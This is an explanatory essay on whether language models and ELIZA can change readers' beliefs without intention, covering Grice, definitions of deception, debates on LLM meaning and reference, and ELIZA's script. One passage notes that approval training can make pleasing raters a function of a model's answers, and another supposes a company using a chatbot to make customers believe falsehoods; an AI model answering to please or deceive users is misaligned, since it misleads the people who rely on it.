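# Can text generators shape readers' beliefs without intention, agency or goals?

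## The question and the terms it needs

A text generator is a program that outputs sentences. Early ones, in the 1960s, followed scripts that a programmer had written. Most of today's are large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and hundreds of millions of people use them to draft letters, look up facts and talk. Philosophers have usually explained how people learn from words in terms of a speaker who means something and wants the hearer to understand it. People disagree about whether a program can mean or want anything, but readers do come to believe things because of what programs output. Much of the argument is about whether words such as "tell" and "deceive" apply to this effect.

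*Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton's philosophical paper on whether language models take part in language, gives a simple example. A user asks a language model for the capital of France, and it outputs "The capital of France is Paris." She believes it and plans a trip or fills in a quiz accordingly. If she then asks about Australia and the model outputs "The capital of Australia is Sydney," she may believe that just as readily, although the capital is Canberra.

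The Sydney sentence raises four questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether it changed her belief, which a researcher can test by asking her before and after she reads it, or by comparing her with people who never saw it. The second is whether anyone communicated with her, which depends on what, if anything, was intended by the words. The third is whether anything deceived or manipulated her, and both of those verbs usually carry an accusation. The fourth is who, if anyone, is responsible for the mistake. It could be the company that runs the program, or a colleague who passed the sentence on without checking it.

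Whether a text changes beliefs, whether someone is using it to communicate or deceive, and whether someone is responsible for its errors are separate questions that can have different answers. A traveller who misreads an accurate timetable forms a false belief, though nobody has deceived him. A liar whom nobody believes has communicated without changing anyone's mind about the facts. A newspaper has to correct a misprint even if no one on its staff intended it.

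Leighton usefully distinguishes responding to norms from owning them. A language model responds to the norms of talk, in that its output changes when a user corrects it, but it does not own them, because nobody can hold it answerable for a claim as one holds a person to a commitment. Gunkel's *AI Signals The Death Of The Author* starts from the reader's wish to know who wrote a text and can vouch for it. He points out that his own professorship gives readers a reason to trust his essay, whereas generated text has no such person behind it. Gunkel welcomes this, and follows the French critic Roland Barthes in holding that readers have always made the meaning of texts for themselves. Even if he is right, that does not settle who should be held responsible when the meaning a reader makes is false and harms her.

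### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, written P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the next token. After "The capital of France is", nearly all of the probability may fall on "Paris", with a little left for "a" or "located". The program draws one token at random using these probabilities, a step called sampling. It adds the token to the text and repeats the process until it draws a token that marks the end. Because the draw is random, the same question can produce different wording the next time, and occasionally a different answer.

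The probabilities come from training. Developers collect a very large body of text and adjust the model's internal numbers so that, at each point in the text, it gives a higher probability to the token that came next. A model with only this training is a base model. People write "Paris" after "The capital of France is" because it is true, so predicting what people write often yields truths. But the procedure doesn't check whether the text is true, so if enough people have written that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the model learns to predict that mistake too.

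To make a chatbot, developers train a language model further on human approval. Usually, people compare two responses to the same request and pick the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the first model to make responses with high predicted scores more probable. Companies also use other kinds of training, such as training on mathematical problems whose answers a program can check. Training on approval reinforces whatever raters prefer, and they tend to prefer accurate responses when they can recognise them.

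### What readers expect of a writer

The standard account of what a hearer or reader expects goes back to the British philosopher Paul Grice. In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) distinguished two senses of "mean". Spots can mean measles, but if the child turns out not to have measles, the spots did not mean it. Grice called this natural meaning. Three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full, even when the conductor has made a mistake. He called this non-natural meaning. We can infer from the rings that the conductor meant something by them, or should have, whereas nobody means anything by spots.

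The Sydney sentence can be false, as the conductor's rings can, but it is unclear whose intention would take the place of the conductor's. Grice had already found that machines complicate the division. He thought that a red traffic light means that the traffic is to stop, and that this still depends in some way on somebody's intentions, even though it sounds odd to say that the city authorities meant it by this particular change of the light. *Natural Meaning for Natural Language* goes further and argues that instruments that display information in words at least blur the line between natural signs and language.

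One might try to define meaning by a sign's effects, without appealing to a speaker's intentions. Grice considered a theory of this kind from the American philosopher C. L. Stevenson. Roughly, a sign has meaning if conditioning gives it a tendency to produce some attitude in an audience, and gives speakers with that attitude a tendency to produce the sign. Grice's counterexample is a tail coat. People put one on when they expect to go to a dance, and onlookers conclude that they are going to one, but putting on the coat does not mean that one is going to a dance in the way a sentence does. If Grice is right, an experiment can show that generated sentences reliably change beliefs without settling whether anyone communicated.

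On this account, to mean something is to try to produce a belief in an audience partly through the audience's recognition of that intention. Someone who leaves another man's handkerchief at the scene of a murder, so that the detective will suspect its owner, is trying to produce a belief but tells the detective nothing, because the plan requires that the detective not notice the attempt. Acting openly is not enough either. If a friend shows a man a photograph of his wife being too familiar with someone else, he will grow suspicious, but he would do so even if the friend had left it in the room by accident. If the friend draws the same scene instead, the effect depends on whether the man takes the friend to be informing him or just doodling, so only the drawing is a case of meaning something. The recognition must also give the audience a reason to believe, so a grunt that made a man blush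 by reflex would not qualify.

On this analysis, the man who looks at the drawing is persuaded because he thinks someone is informing him, and he could be mistaken about that. The user who reads about Sydney may likewise suppose that something is informing her, and this can lead her to believe what she reads whether or not the supposition is true. She may also believe it without supposing that the program means anything, if its earlier outputs have proved right and she relies on it as she relies on a thermometer. Measuring her belief alone will not show which way she came to hold it.

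Readers also infer more than a sentence states. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, explained this by a cooperative principle, under which participants expect one another to contribute what the accepted purpose of the exchange requires at that stage. He detailed the principle in four groups of maxims.

- Quantity: give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more.
- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack adequate evidence for.
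- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly, and avoid ambiguity.

In Grice's example, a driver standing beside a car that will not move tells a passer-by that he is out of petrol, and the passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The driver concludes that the garage is, or at least may be, open with petrol to sell, though the passer-by has not said so. He reasons that the reply would be irrelevant if the passer-by thought the garage was shut. The passer-by shows no sign of refusing to cooperate, so must think that the garage is, or may be, open. This inference depends on what the passer-by thinks and is willing to do.

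The driver might instead type his problem into a phone, get the same sentence from a text generator, and start walking. If opening hours played no part in producing the sentence, his inference that the garage is open has no support. If the garage has in fact been shut for years, the sentence can still be true, but the driver now has a false belief that it didn't state.

Grice asked why hearers are entitled to assume that speakers are cooperating. His first answer, which he called dull, was that people do cooperate, having learned to as children and finding it easier to tell the truth than to invent lies. He also hoped to show that cooperating is rational for anyone who cares about giving and receiving information, but admitted he was not certain he could. Both answers concern people, but a program trained on what cooperative people wrote will also produce sentences that mostly appear to follow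 the maxims. This gives a reader some reason to assume cooperation, though a weaker one than Grice had in mind.

J. L. Austin called the effects of speech on an audience perlocutionary. In lectures published as *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), he distinguished what a speaker does in saying something, such as warning, from what the speaker brings about by saying it, such as belief or alarm. A speaker can alarm people without meaning to, so the term applies to both the driver's belief and the user's, whether or not the program has intentions.

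### Intention, agency, goal and function

When people talk about what a program is "trying" to do, they mix several notions. One is intention, a mental state that represents an outcome and, unlike a wish, commits a person to bringing it about. A woman who intends to catch an early train sets her alarm for five, packs the night before and turns down a late dinner because she is committed to catching it.

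Agency is the capacity to act for one's own ends. A fox that digs under a henhouse fence has agency in this sense, because it wants the hens and nobody directed it to get them. Some philosophers also require the ability to reflect on one's ends, which would probably exclude the fox.

In a weaker sense, a goal is an outcome towards which a system adjusts its behaviour. A thermostat has a goal in this sense, because if someone opens a window, it runs the heating for longer to keep the room at the set temperature. The goal is not the thermostat's own, because the householder chose the temperature, and the device has no mind that represents it.

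A thing's function is an effect that helps explain why the thing exists. The heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but only the pumping is its function, because the sound doesn't help explain why animals have hearts, even though it is useful to doctors. Natural selection gave the heart its function. Design does the same for a tin opener, and training can do it for a language model. If a way of answering became more probable because raters liked it, then pleasing raters is a function of that way of answering, even if no one at the company wanted this. Whether the model also has goals is a harder question, and the answer depends partly on what people instruct the model to do.

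Intention is easily confused with "intentionality", which in philosophy means being about something, as a map is about a place without intending anything. Leighton objects that critics claim language models lack communicative intentions and then conclude that their output cannot be about the world, which does not follow. He also points to the intentions of the people who build, prompt and deploy the programs. When a user has a model draft an email, the communicative intention is the user's.

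The intentional stance is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires in order to predict its behaviour. His best-known example is a chess computer. An opponent could in principle predict its moves from its circuits or program, but does better to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules. The stance often works on things that few people credit with minds. Dennett also held that having beliefs is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour the stance predicts reliably and in detail. Critics reply that a system can be predictable in this way without having a mind. On either view, a reader who adopts the stance towards a chatbot does not thereby learn what is inside it.

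### Deception and manipulation by definition

The dictionary defines deceiving as causing someone to believe what is false. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) objects mainly that this is too broad, since a white object that looks red in a certain light would count as a deceiver. The traditional definition therefore adds intention. To deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. "Deceive" is also a success verb, so an attempt that produces no false belief is not deception, although a lie that nobody believes is still a lie.

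Philosophers have loosened parts of this definition. Suppose Michael has no opinion about whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, when in fact it is dangerous. Under a revised definition, Michael deceives her, because it is enough that he does not believe what he gets her to believe. A program with no beliefs about Australia would meet that condition, but it would still fail the definition's other requirement, that the deceiver cause the belief intentionally.

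A minority of philosophers also drop the requirement that deception be intentional. If Steffi announces a talk on "Lewis", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis, these philosophers would say she has inadvertently deceived him. Many others would say she has only misled him. But Steffi meant to tell Paul something, so her case does not carry over directly to a source that may have meant nothing.

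Manipulation is a wider notion that covers guilt trips and nagging as well as trickery, and philosophers have not agreed on a definition. Several of the leading proposals require intention. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes Jason Hanna's view that manipulation, or at least some of it, is the intentional use of nonrational influence that makes the target's deliberation worse, and Massimo Renzo's view that the manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons for action. Robert Noggle's account, as Werner states it in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, concerns an agent who intentionally moves a person's attitudes away from norms that the agent accepts. Other philosophers weaken the intention requirement or drop it, and a chatbot trained on users' approval is the hardest case for it.

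Under these definitions, deceiving and manipulating require an intention. If we grant that the program has none, then it neither deceived nor manipulated the user with the Sydney sentence, whatever she came to believe. The conclusion would be the same if the sentence convinced ten thousand people that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Under the dictionary's definition, by contrast, causing a false belief is enough for deception, regardless of the program's inner workings.

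Anyone who disagrees with the traditional verdict therefore has to reject one of its premises, either by arguing that the program does have intentions or by changing the definition. The verdict applies only to the program. People can still lie to one another through machines, for instance by typing false answers into a bank's cash machine. A company that set up a chatbot to make its customers believe something false would meet the traditional definition once they believed it.

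## Words traced by an ant in sand

The simplest way to take intention out of a text is to take away its author, as the American philosopher Hilary Putnam did in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). He imagined an ant crawling over sand and leaving a line that happens to look like a caricature of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and is not trying to draw anybody. Putnam concluded that the line does not depict Churchill, although a passer-by may well see his face in it. He thought the line would not represent Churchill even if it happened to spell out his name.

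In *Against Theory* (1982), the literary critics Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels imagine someone walking along a beach who finds marks that spell out a stanza by Wordsworth, and reads it without wondering who wrote it. Then a wave washes in and, as it recedes, leaves the next stanza below. The walker now has to suppose either that someone intended the marks or that they are an accident. Knapp and Michaels argued that if the marks are an accident, they only look like words. They were arguing against critics who hoped to work out what a text means first and then decide how much the author's intention matters.

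Poems seldom tell readers facts, so a warning is a better test of whether unintended marks can give a reader a belief. Suppose waves leave marks in the sand that spell "Quicksand ahead", and a walker reads them and turns back. Reading the marks has led her to believe there is quicksand ahead, although nobody was telling her anything.

### The argument that generated text means nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, put generated text in the same class as the ant's trail. They argue that a sentence has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if its producer has certain intentions, and that language models cannot have them. If both claims are right, "The capital of France is Paris" means nothing when a model outputs it.

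Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend the claim about intentions with an ambiguous word. Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." "Bat" can refer to a flying mammal or a piece of sports equipment, and what she has said seems to depend on which she had in mind, even if the surroundings point to the other. Suppose Sita believes she is looking at the animal, while everyone else in the room can see that it is the sports equipment. They will naturally take her to have said something true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people who knew what she believed would call her statement false, so her intention helped to determine what she said even though her listeners had good reason to interpret it differently. If Sita is only repeating a sentence she overheard, without knowing which kind of bat the first speaker meant, that speaker's intention determines what she says.

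The words of many sentences don't fully determine what the sentences mean. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses," either woman may be wearing the glasses, and either may own them. "Malik is quite tall" is true of a 130-centimetre five-year-old if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-old boys, but false if the speaker is comparing him with people in general. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that when a language model outputs such a sentence, and nothing in the user's prompt settles the matter, there is no fact about which meaning the sentence has.

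Examples like these show at most that intentions settle ambiguities, and many sentences do not seem ambiguous. Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore add a more general argument. Marks and sounds have no meaning by themselves. They get it from conventions, which could have been different and which vary between communities. In Toronto, "There is something in the boot" is about footwear, but in London it may be about a car. Something has to connect each use of a word with one set of conventions, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye think it is the speaker's intention, together with her beliefs about how others will understand her. She need not be aware of any of this, because on their account her intention can be implicit. It consists in the fact that a certain thought of hers explains what she says.

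This general argument is less convincing than the example of the bat. Most people can feel the difference that Sita's intention makes, but it is not obvious that only an intention could connect a sentence with English. The sentence's history or the people it reaches might do so. Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves accept that a speaker in Toronto cannot make "boot" refer to part of a car merely by intending it.

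Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models lack the necessary intentions because of how the programs work. Text is split into tokens according to how often strings of characters occur, so the tokens often fail to match units of meaning, and "bat" gets the same number whichever thing the writer meant. The network that processes these numbers could equally process images, proteins or brain scans, and it cannot detect that its data are language. It is trained to predict tokens. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that if a model has anything like beliefs, they are beliefs about which tokens tend to occur together. They contrast this with Sita, who tells someone which subway train to take from Jackson Heights to New York University. Her memories of facts about trains and stations lead her to say what she says.

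The two uses of "bat" do start out as the same number. But in a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adjusts the representation of a word based on other words in the text. After a few layers, "bat" in a sentence that has already mentioned caves has a different representation from "bat" in one that has mentioned cricket. The model can therefore distinguish the two uses, at least when the context makes clear which is meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still reply that a difference between two lists of numbers does not connect either list with animals.

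### Meaning that the reader supplies

Anyone who accepts the argument has to explain how people learn anything from chatbots. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's explanation is ersatz meaning, which a reader gives to marks by treating them as if a competent speaker had produced them. Suppose an ant's trail happens to form the sentence about the bat. Sita will read it automatically, even if she knows how it came about, and will take "bat" to mean whichever kind comes to mind. If pressed, she will agree that the trail itself means nothing.

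This pretence is often useful with a chatbot. A user asks whether any mammals can fly, and reads that a bat is a mammal and can fly. She takes "bat" to refer to the animal, because the answer would otherwise be irrelevant and obviously false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye recommend choosing the reading from which one can expect to learn the most. They follow this advice themselves when they use ChatGPT's figure for the average height of a five-year-old boy, 102 to 109 centimetres.

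The idea of pretence fits a reader who knows where a text came from, but the walker who turns back from the quicksand believes, rather than pretends, that somebody wrote the warning.

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller described a reader with this kind of false belief in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus, which has never seen the islands, taps the cable and learns from patterns alone how B tends to answer A. It then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. When A describes a catapult she has designed for throwing coconuts, the octopus can reply with praise, and she does not notice the switch. When a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus cannot give useful advice, because it cannot connect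 the words with bears or sticks.

Bender and Koller used the story to argue that no system can learn meaning from the form of words alone. The story has dated as a prediction of what language models would fail to do, because people have written a good deal about bears and sticks and a chatbot can usually produce a sensible reply. It holds up better as an account of how A interprets the messages. She assumes that whoever sends English sentences means something by them, and that the sender is B, so she works out what B would mean. The octopus in the story intends to pass for B, but a machine that replied in the same way without any intention would have had the same effect on her.

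Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) extended the point to language models in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. People understand one another partly by inferring what the other person knows and intends, and they do the same with generated text out of habit. The researchers argue that if nobody meant anything by the text, the coherence readers find in it comes from the readers themselves. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the same readers find no coherence in a page of random letters. Habit explains why they look for meaning, but whether they find it also depends on the text.

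In literary theory, the postulated author is the writer a reader imagines in order to interpret a text, whether or not a real one exists. *Texts Without Authors*, a philosophical paper on literature produced by machines, uses the idea to explain how such works can have a meaning. In one of its examples, the wind arranges a cluster of rocks into a verse of Shakespeare. Left alone, the rocks only look like a text, but if an artist photographs them and presents them as literature, they become a text without an author. If that text has a definite meaning, it is an informed audience's best guess at what an ideal author, with full command of the language, meant by it.

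Imagining an author limits what a text can mean, since some guesses about an author are better than others. No one who knows when Orwell wrote *Animal Farm* can reasonably read it as an allegory of the 2016 American election. Imagining an author also allows for meanings that no single sentence carries. For example, Stephen Marche wrote the detective story *Death of an Author* almost entirely with language models, and a reader can take it to be about how it was made.

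*Texts Without Authors* concerns literary meaning, which goes beyond the literal meaning of sentences, but it describes a procedure very close to the one behind ersatz meaning. In both, a reader imagines a speaker and asks what that speaker would have meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think this produces a useful substitute for meaning, while *Texts Without Authors* treats it as a way of determining what a text really means. The two papers largely agree about what readers do, though neither tested any readers.

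*Incorporating Machine-Others* (Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran, 2026) reports that users of automated insulin delivery systems attribute words to the devices, which look nothing like a person or even a robot. This suggests that people need few cues to imagine a conversational partner, and generated text gives them many more. Cuffari and colleagues call such text "purpose-structured" because it has the form of text that people write for a purpose, although the researchers think the program has no purposes of its own. They suspect that users may do more of the interpreting than they would with another person.

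### Meaning that words might inherit

Other philosophers think that generated sentences do have meaning, and that it comes from the people who wrote the training text. Many of them start from semantic externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind. According to the philosopher Saul Kripke, someone first gives a person a name, and others then pick it up from one another in a chain. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, illustrates this with Martha, who lives far from any news and first hears of Barack Obama from a conspiracy theorist, who tells her that he was not born in the United States. This is all she has heard about Obama, and it is false, but when she repeats it she is still talking about him.

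Mandelkern and Linzen apply this idea to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt an example of theirs, in which Lucy reads on an unreliable web page that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats this to her teacher. Gödel proved it, so Lucy has said something false about Peano, although she knows nothing else about him. Mandelkern and Linzen think a language model can be in Lucy's position, because its training data consist of words that people have already used to refer to things. On their view, those histories of use are enough to fix what the words refer to when the model outputs them.

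Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with a remark of Kripke's. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark is not using it to refer to the emperor. To borrow a name, a speaker must intend to use it as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that some very slight intention may be necessary. They admit that they have no clear argument that language models can have it, but they see no clear argument that models cannot. Hattiangadi and Schoubye believe they have given an argument that models cannot, but it repeats the argument about tokens and training, so their reply is only as strong as that argument.

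Koch says that the intention to follow earlier usage serves to keep later uses of a name in line with earlier ones, and that in a language model, the design does this instead. Engineers build the model to apply words as its training texts do, and it cannot decide to reuse a name for something new, such as an aardvark. Two critics doubt that the model uses words in this way. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, points out that people call a beach ball red because they can see it, whereas a language model cannot see. Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, objects that the model does not process its training texts as sentences about anybody. It uses them as a researcher might use philosophy books to count how often philosophers write "and", ignoring the arguments.

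Green reaches Koch's conclusion by a less demanding argument. He can utter the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" without knowing what it means, as long as he is sensitive to the fact that it is a sentence with a noun and a verb. Austin called this a phatic act. The words still mean that the dog barks, and Green may have said something true without knowing it. Dust that settled on the floor in the shape of the same sentence would not form words, because grammar played no part in how it fell. Language models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they produce real words with their usual meanings. He accepts that "Aristotle" in a model's output may sometimes be ambiguous between the philosopher and the shipping magnate, but human speakers also speak ambiguously without noticing.

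Green accuses Bender and colleagues of fallaciously inferring that if nobody meant anything by a text, its words lack their meaning in the language. Hattiangadi and Schoubye avoid this mistake by arguing separately that a word has its conventional meaning on a given occasion only if an intention connects it with the convention. The Swahili sentence does not refute them, because Green presumably intends to speak Swahili and so could borrow the meaning, as Sita does when she repeats what she overheard.

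Cappelen and Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) explains reference without appealing to intentions. It proposes that a name in a system's output refers to the dominant causal source of the information the system associates with that name. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people share the name Muhammad. If a famous boxer is the dominant source of a model's information under that name, the proposal implies that a message telling another Muhammad his credit score refers to the boxer. This objection assumes that the model keeps one undivided record for each name, which repeats the mistake about "bat". Their other objection is better. Effects do not in general represent their causes, so Cappelen and Dever still have to explain why names in a system's output represent theirs.

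Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, compare language models with photocopiers. If a page from a biography of Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, the copy is still about Shakespeare, though nobody meant to make it. But language models often produce sentences that nobody has written before, so Lederman and Mahowald have to explain what a new sentence could inherit from existing text. They begin with a program that draws single words at random from its training text. Each word is a copy and means what the original meant. If the words happen to form "Shakespeare was born in 1564", Lederman and Mahowald judge that the sentence as a whole means nothing, because it is a fluke, like sand that the wind has blown into letters.

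By contrast, a program that changes the name in a sentence written by a person might produce "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but, they think, meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original. Their rough test for this kind of dependence is whether the output reliably has a property when the training text has it, and would lack that property if the training text lacked it. They suggest using intelligibility as the property rather than grammaticality, since even "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical. A string of words is intelligible if someone could understand it according to the conventions of the language.

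Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* has a meaning, because the machine preserves what Carson wrote. They think intelligibility is either too easy to achieve or impossible. A reader could interpret any marks using some possible language, and if that is enough for understanding, generated text has only ersatz meaning. If the reader's interpretation must match what the producer had in mind, nobody can understand a language model, because it had nothing in mind. They add that the models respond to statistics, not to meaning. If another group of people used the same sentences as English speakers, in the same proportions, but meant wildly different things by them, a model trained on their texts would be exactly the same as one trained on ours.

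This last argument would count equally against the photocopier. The machine responds only to the marks on the page and would copy those people's books exactly as it copies Carson's, yet each copy would mean what its own author meant. A process can therefore pass on meaning without responding to it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's stronger point is that composing a new text differs from copying one. Lederman and Mahowald themselves raise a problem of this sort, which is that a language model can invent a name for something new, and the name then has no earlier use from which to inherit its meaning. They suggest that such cases would be easy to explain if the models had beliefs and intentions, as they might on a view like Dennett's.

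Wheeler finds the missing purpose in the engineers. His example is a thermostat that displays the sentence "The temperature is 70.3 F." The thermostat has no intentions, but its makers designed it to display true sentences, and it does when it works. In Wheeler's view, ChatGPT's designers likewise made a system for producing true sentences that are relevant to people's questions. The comparison is too generous to ChatGPT, because the thermostat's display depends on a sensor in the room and training on text provides nothing comparable. Wheeler also bases his account of how the program works partly on asking ChatGPT, whose answers on the subject at best repeat what its makers and others have published.

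### Influence without meaning

All of these philosophers can accept that people form beliefs from generated text. On the strictest view, held by Hattiangadi and Schoubye, the marks that spell "Quicksand ahead" mean nothing, but the walker still turns back. So even a good argument that generated text is meaningless cannot show that it does not affect readers' beliefs.

The dispute does affect how one describes what happened. If "The capital of Australia is Sydney" means nothing when a language model outputs it, then the output is not false, because only something with a meaning can be false. A user who comes to believe that Sydney is the capital still has a false belief. If the output means nothing, the model also has not made a claim or told a lie, because both require it to have said something.

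The marks on the beach have their effect only if someone reads them. A walker who knew only Swahili would learn nothing from them. The effect therefore depends indirectly on intention, because readers learned the language from people who meant things by it. Razeghi (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI*, similarly treats a language model's outputs as proposals that guide action only once a person takes them up.

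A person can also read a sentence without believing it. If the walker had watched the waves make the marks, she would still have read "Quicksand ahead", but she would have had no reason to expect quicksand. A chance message mostly persuades people who are mistaken about where it came from. Chatbot users usually know that a program produced the text, and they often believe it anyway. In many cases they are right to believe it, which the example of the ant's trail cannot explain.

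Part of the explanation is that a language model's output is readable nearly every time. Koch's example of an accident is a random letter generator that produces "Kripke was a philosopher", which is 24 characters including spaces. A generator that chose evenly among 26 letters and a space would have a 1 in 27²⁴ chance of producing that string on a given attempt, or about 1 in 2 × 10³⁴.

More importantly, a language model's output depends on what the user asks. A question about flying mammals gets sentences about flying mammals, whereas the ant would have left the same trail whoever was looking. The output also depends on what people have written, including their mistakes. Lederman and Mahowald test for this kind of dependence. Whether or not it gives the output meaning, it gives a reader some reason to believe the output on subjects that people have written about accurately. It also makes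 errors systematic, since a model can give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks a certain question, while an ant's trail misleads only those who happen to pass it.

This dependence requires no intention in the program. But it does give readable output a function, because training kept the adjustments that made the output more like what people write, whereas no similar process produced the ant's trail.

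Wheeler borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who imagined an accidental duplicate of himself, the Swampman. In Wheeler's version, an accident produces an exact duplicate of a trained language model. No one designed or trained the duplicate, and its words have no history of use. Wheeler holds that it would not be providing truths. But it would answer every question as the original does, and a user who asked it for the capital of France would plan the same trip to Paris. A model's history may well determine whether its output has a meaning or a function, but a duplicate without that history would change the same beliefs, as long as people trusted it as much as the original.

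## ELIZA, a program that follows a script

Unlike an ant's trail, ELIZA's output had a designer. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote the program, usually called the first chatbot, in the mid-1960s. A user typed a sentence on a typewriter connected to a computer, and the program typed a reply. Some users seemed to feel that it understood them. Weizenbaum had wanted to create that impression, so arguably he was the one influencing them and the program was only his instrument.

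### How ELIZA produces a reply

*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program in two parts. One contains general instructions for taking sentences apart and building new ones. The other is a script, a list of keywords and rules that a person can rewrite without changing the rest of the program. The best-known script, DOCTOR, makes ELIZA respond roughly as a Rogerian psychotherapist, a follower of the psychologist Carl Rogers, would. These therapists mostly reflect what patients say back to them instead of giving advice.

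ELIZA reads the user's sentence from left to right and looks up each word in the script's list of keywords. Some keywords have a rank, such as 50 for "computer" (the highest in the script), 2 for "my" and 0 for "I". If a sentence contains several keywords, the program starts with the rules for the one with the highest rank. Weizenbaum's example is "I know everybody laughed at me." A reply based on "I" might be "You say you know everybody laughed at you." He ranked "everybody" higher because people who use the word often have a particular person or event in mind, so it is better to ask who.

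Each keyword has decomposition rules, which are patterns for splitting a sentence. In a pattern, 0 stands for any number of words, including none. The pattern (0 YOU 0 ME) fits "It seems that you hate me" and splits it into "it seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". A reassembly rule then builds a reply from the pieces. The rule (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU) puts the third piece into a stock phrase, which gives "What makes you think I hate you". The rule would insert "admire" or a nonsense word in the same way, because it doesn't use the meaning of the third piece.

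In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum printed the whole DOCTOR script, so anyone can work out a reply by hand. Suppose a user types "Well, my boyfriend made me come here."

1. "Well" is not a keyword. When the program reaches the comma it has found no keyword, so it deletes everything up to that point.
2. "My" is a keyword, and the program replaces it with "your". It also replaces "me" with "you". It finds no other keywords, and the text is now "your boyfriend made you come here".
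3. The first pattern for "my" requires a family word, such as "mother" or "brother", somewhere after "your". "Boyfriend" is not among the script's family words, so the pattern does not fit.
4. The second pattern, (0 YOUR 0), does fit. The first piece is empty, the second is "your", and the third is "boyfriend made you come here".
5. The first reassembly rule for this pattern is (YOUR 3). The program types "Your boyfriend made you come here".

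The next time an input fits this pattern, ELIZA applies the next reassembly rule, which produces a question about why the user says so. It uses every rule for a pattern before repeating one.

If a sentence contains no keyword, ELIZA usually types a stock reply such as "Please go on" or "I am not sure I understand you fully", but sometimes it uses a reply it made earlier. Whenever "my" is the highest-ranking keyword, the program makes a second reply and stores it. In the conversation that Weizenbaum published, it made one by putting "Does that have anything to do with the fact that" in front of the user's sentence about her boyfriend. Later, after talking about her father, the user typed only "Bullies." The script had no rule for that word, and the program typed the oldest reply in its queue, which was the one about the boyfriend. The reply looks as if it came from a perceptive listener who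 had connected the father, the bullies and the boyfriend.

Weizenbaum's code for ELIZA was missing for decades. *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA* (Shrager, 2021) announced its release with the permission of Weizenbaum's estate. *ELIZA Reanimated* (Lane, Hay and colleagues, 2025) describes running it again on a restored version of MIT's original operating system. The restored program reproduces ELIZA's half of the published conversation almost exactly, so simple rules of this kind almost certainly produced those replies.

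### Why the script imitates a psychotherapist

Playing a psychotherapist allowed ELIZA to converse with almost no knowledge. In Weizenbaum's example, a patient tells a psychiatrist that she went for a long boat ride, and he replies, "Tell me about boats." She will assume that he has some purpose in asking, not that he has never heard of boats. If a travel agent gave the same reply, she would probably take it as a sign of ignorance.

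This is the kind of inference that Grice's driver makes about the garage, but the patient has more freedom. The driver has to find a thought that would make the passer-by's reply relevant to petrol, whereas a therapist's question can be relevant to almost anything. Weizenbaum said that the speaker herself contributes the knowledge and insight she credits to such a partner. He thought that a puzzling reply could even raise her opinion of the partner, since she may look for a clever reason behind it. But if she has to invent too many such reasons, she will eventually decide that the partner isn't so clever.

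Harold Garfinkel, a sociologist who worked with ELIZA in the late 1960s, had already found something similar in experiments where he answered people's questions with "yes" or "no" at random. Participants made sense of the answers anyway, and many were satisfied with them.

ELIZA's users also had instructions. According to Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, new users were told to imagine having a problem, pretend they were talking to a psychiatrist about it, and never step out of that role. If they did, the replies quickly got worse. So a user who typed as though ELIZA understood her may only have been following instructions.

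People who only read the published conversation also supply its continuity. Weizenbaum hoped that his readers had found the conversation smooth and natural, then pointed out that every reply from ELIZA except the last depended only on the sentence just before it.

### What Weizenbaum saw

Weizenbaum reported in 1966 that some people had been "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. He did not report how many there were, what they had been told beforehand or what finally convinced them.

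Weizenbaum's best-known story is about his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for a long time and asked to try it. As he told it in 1967, she knew she was talking to a machine. After typing a few sentences, she turned to him and asked, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" He took this as evidence of how well the program kept up the illusion of understanding.

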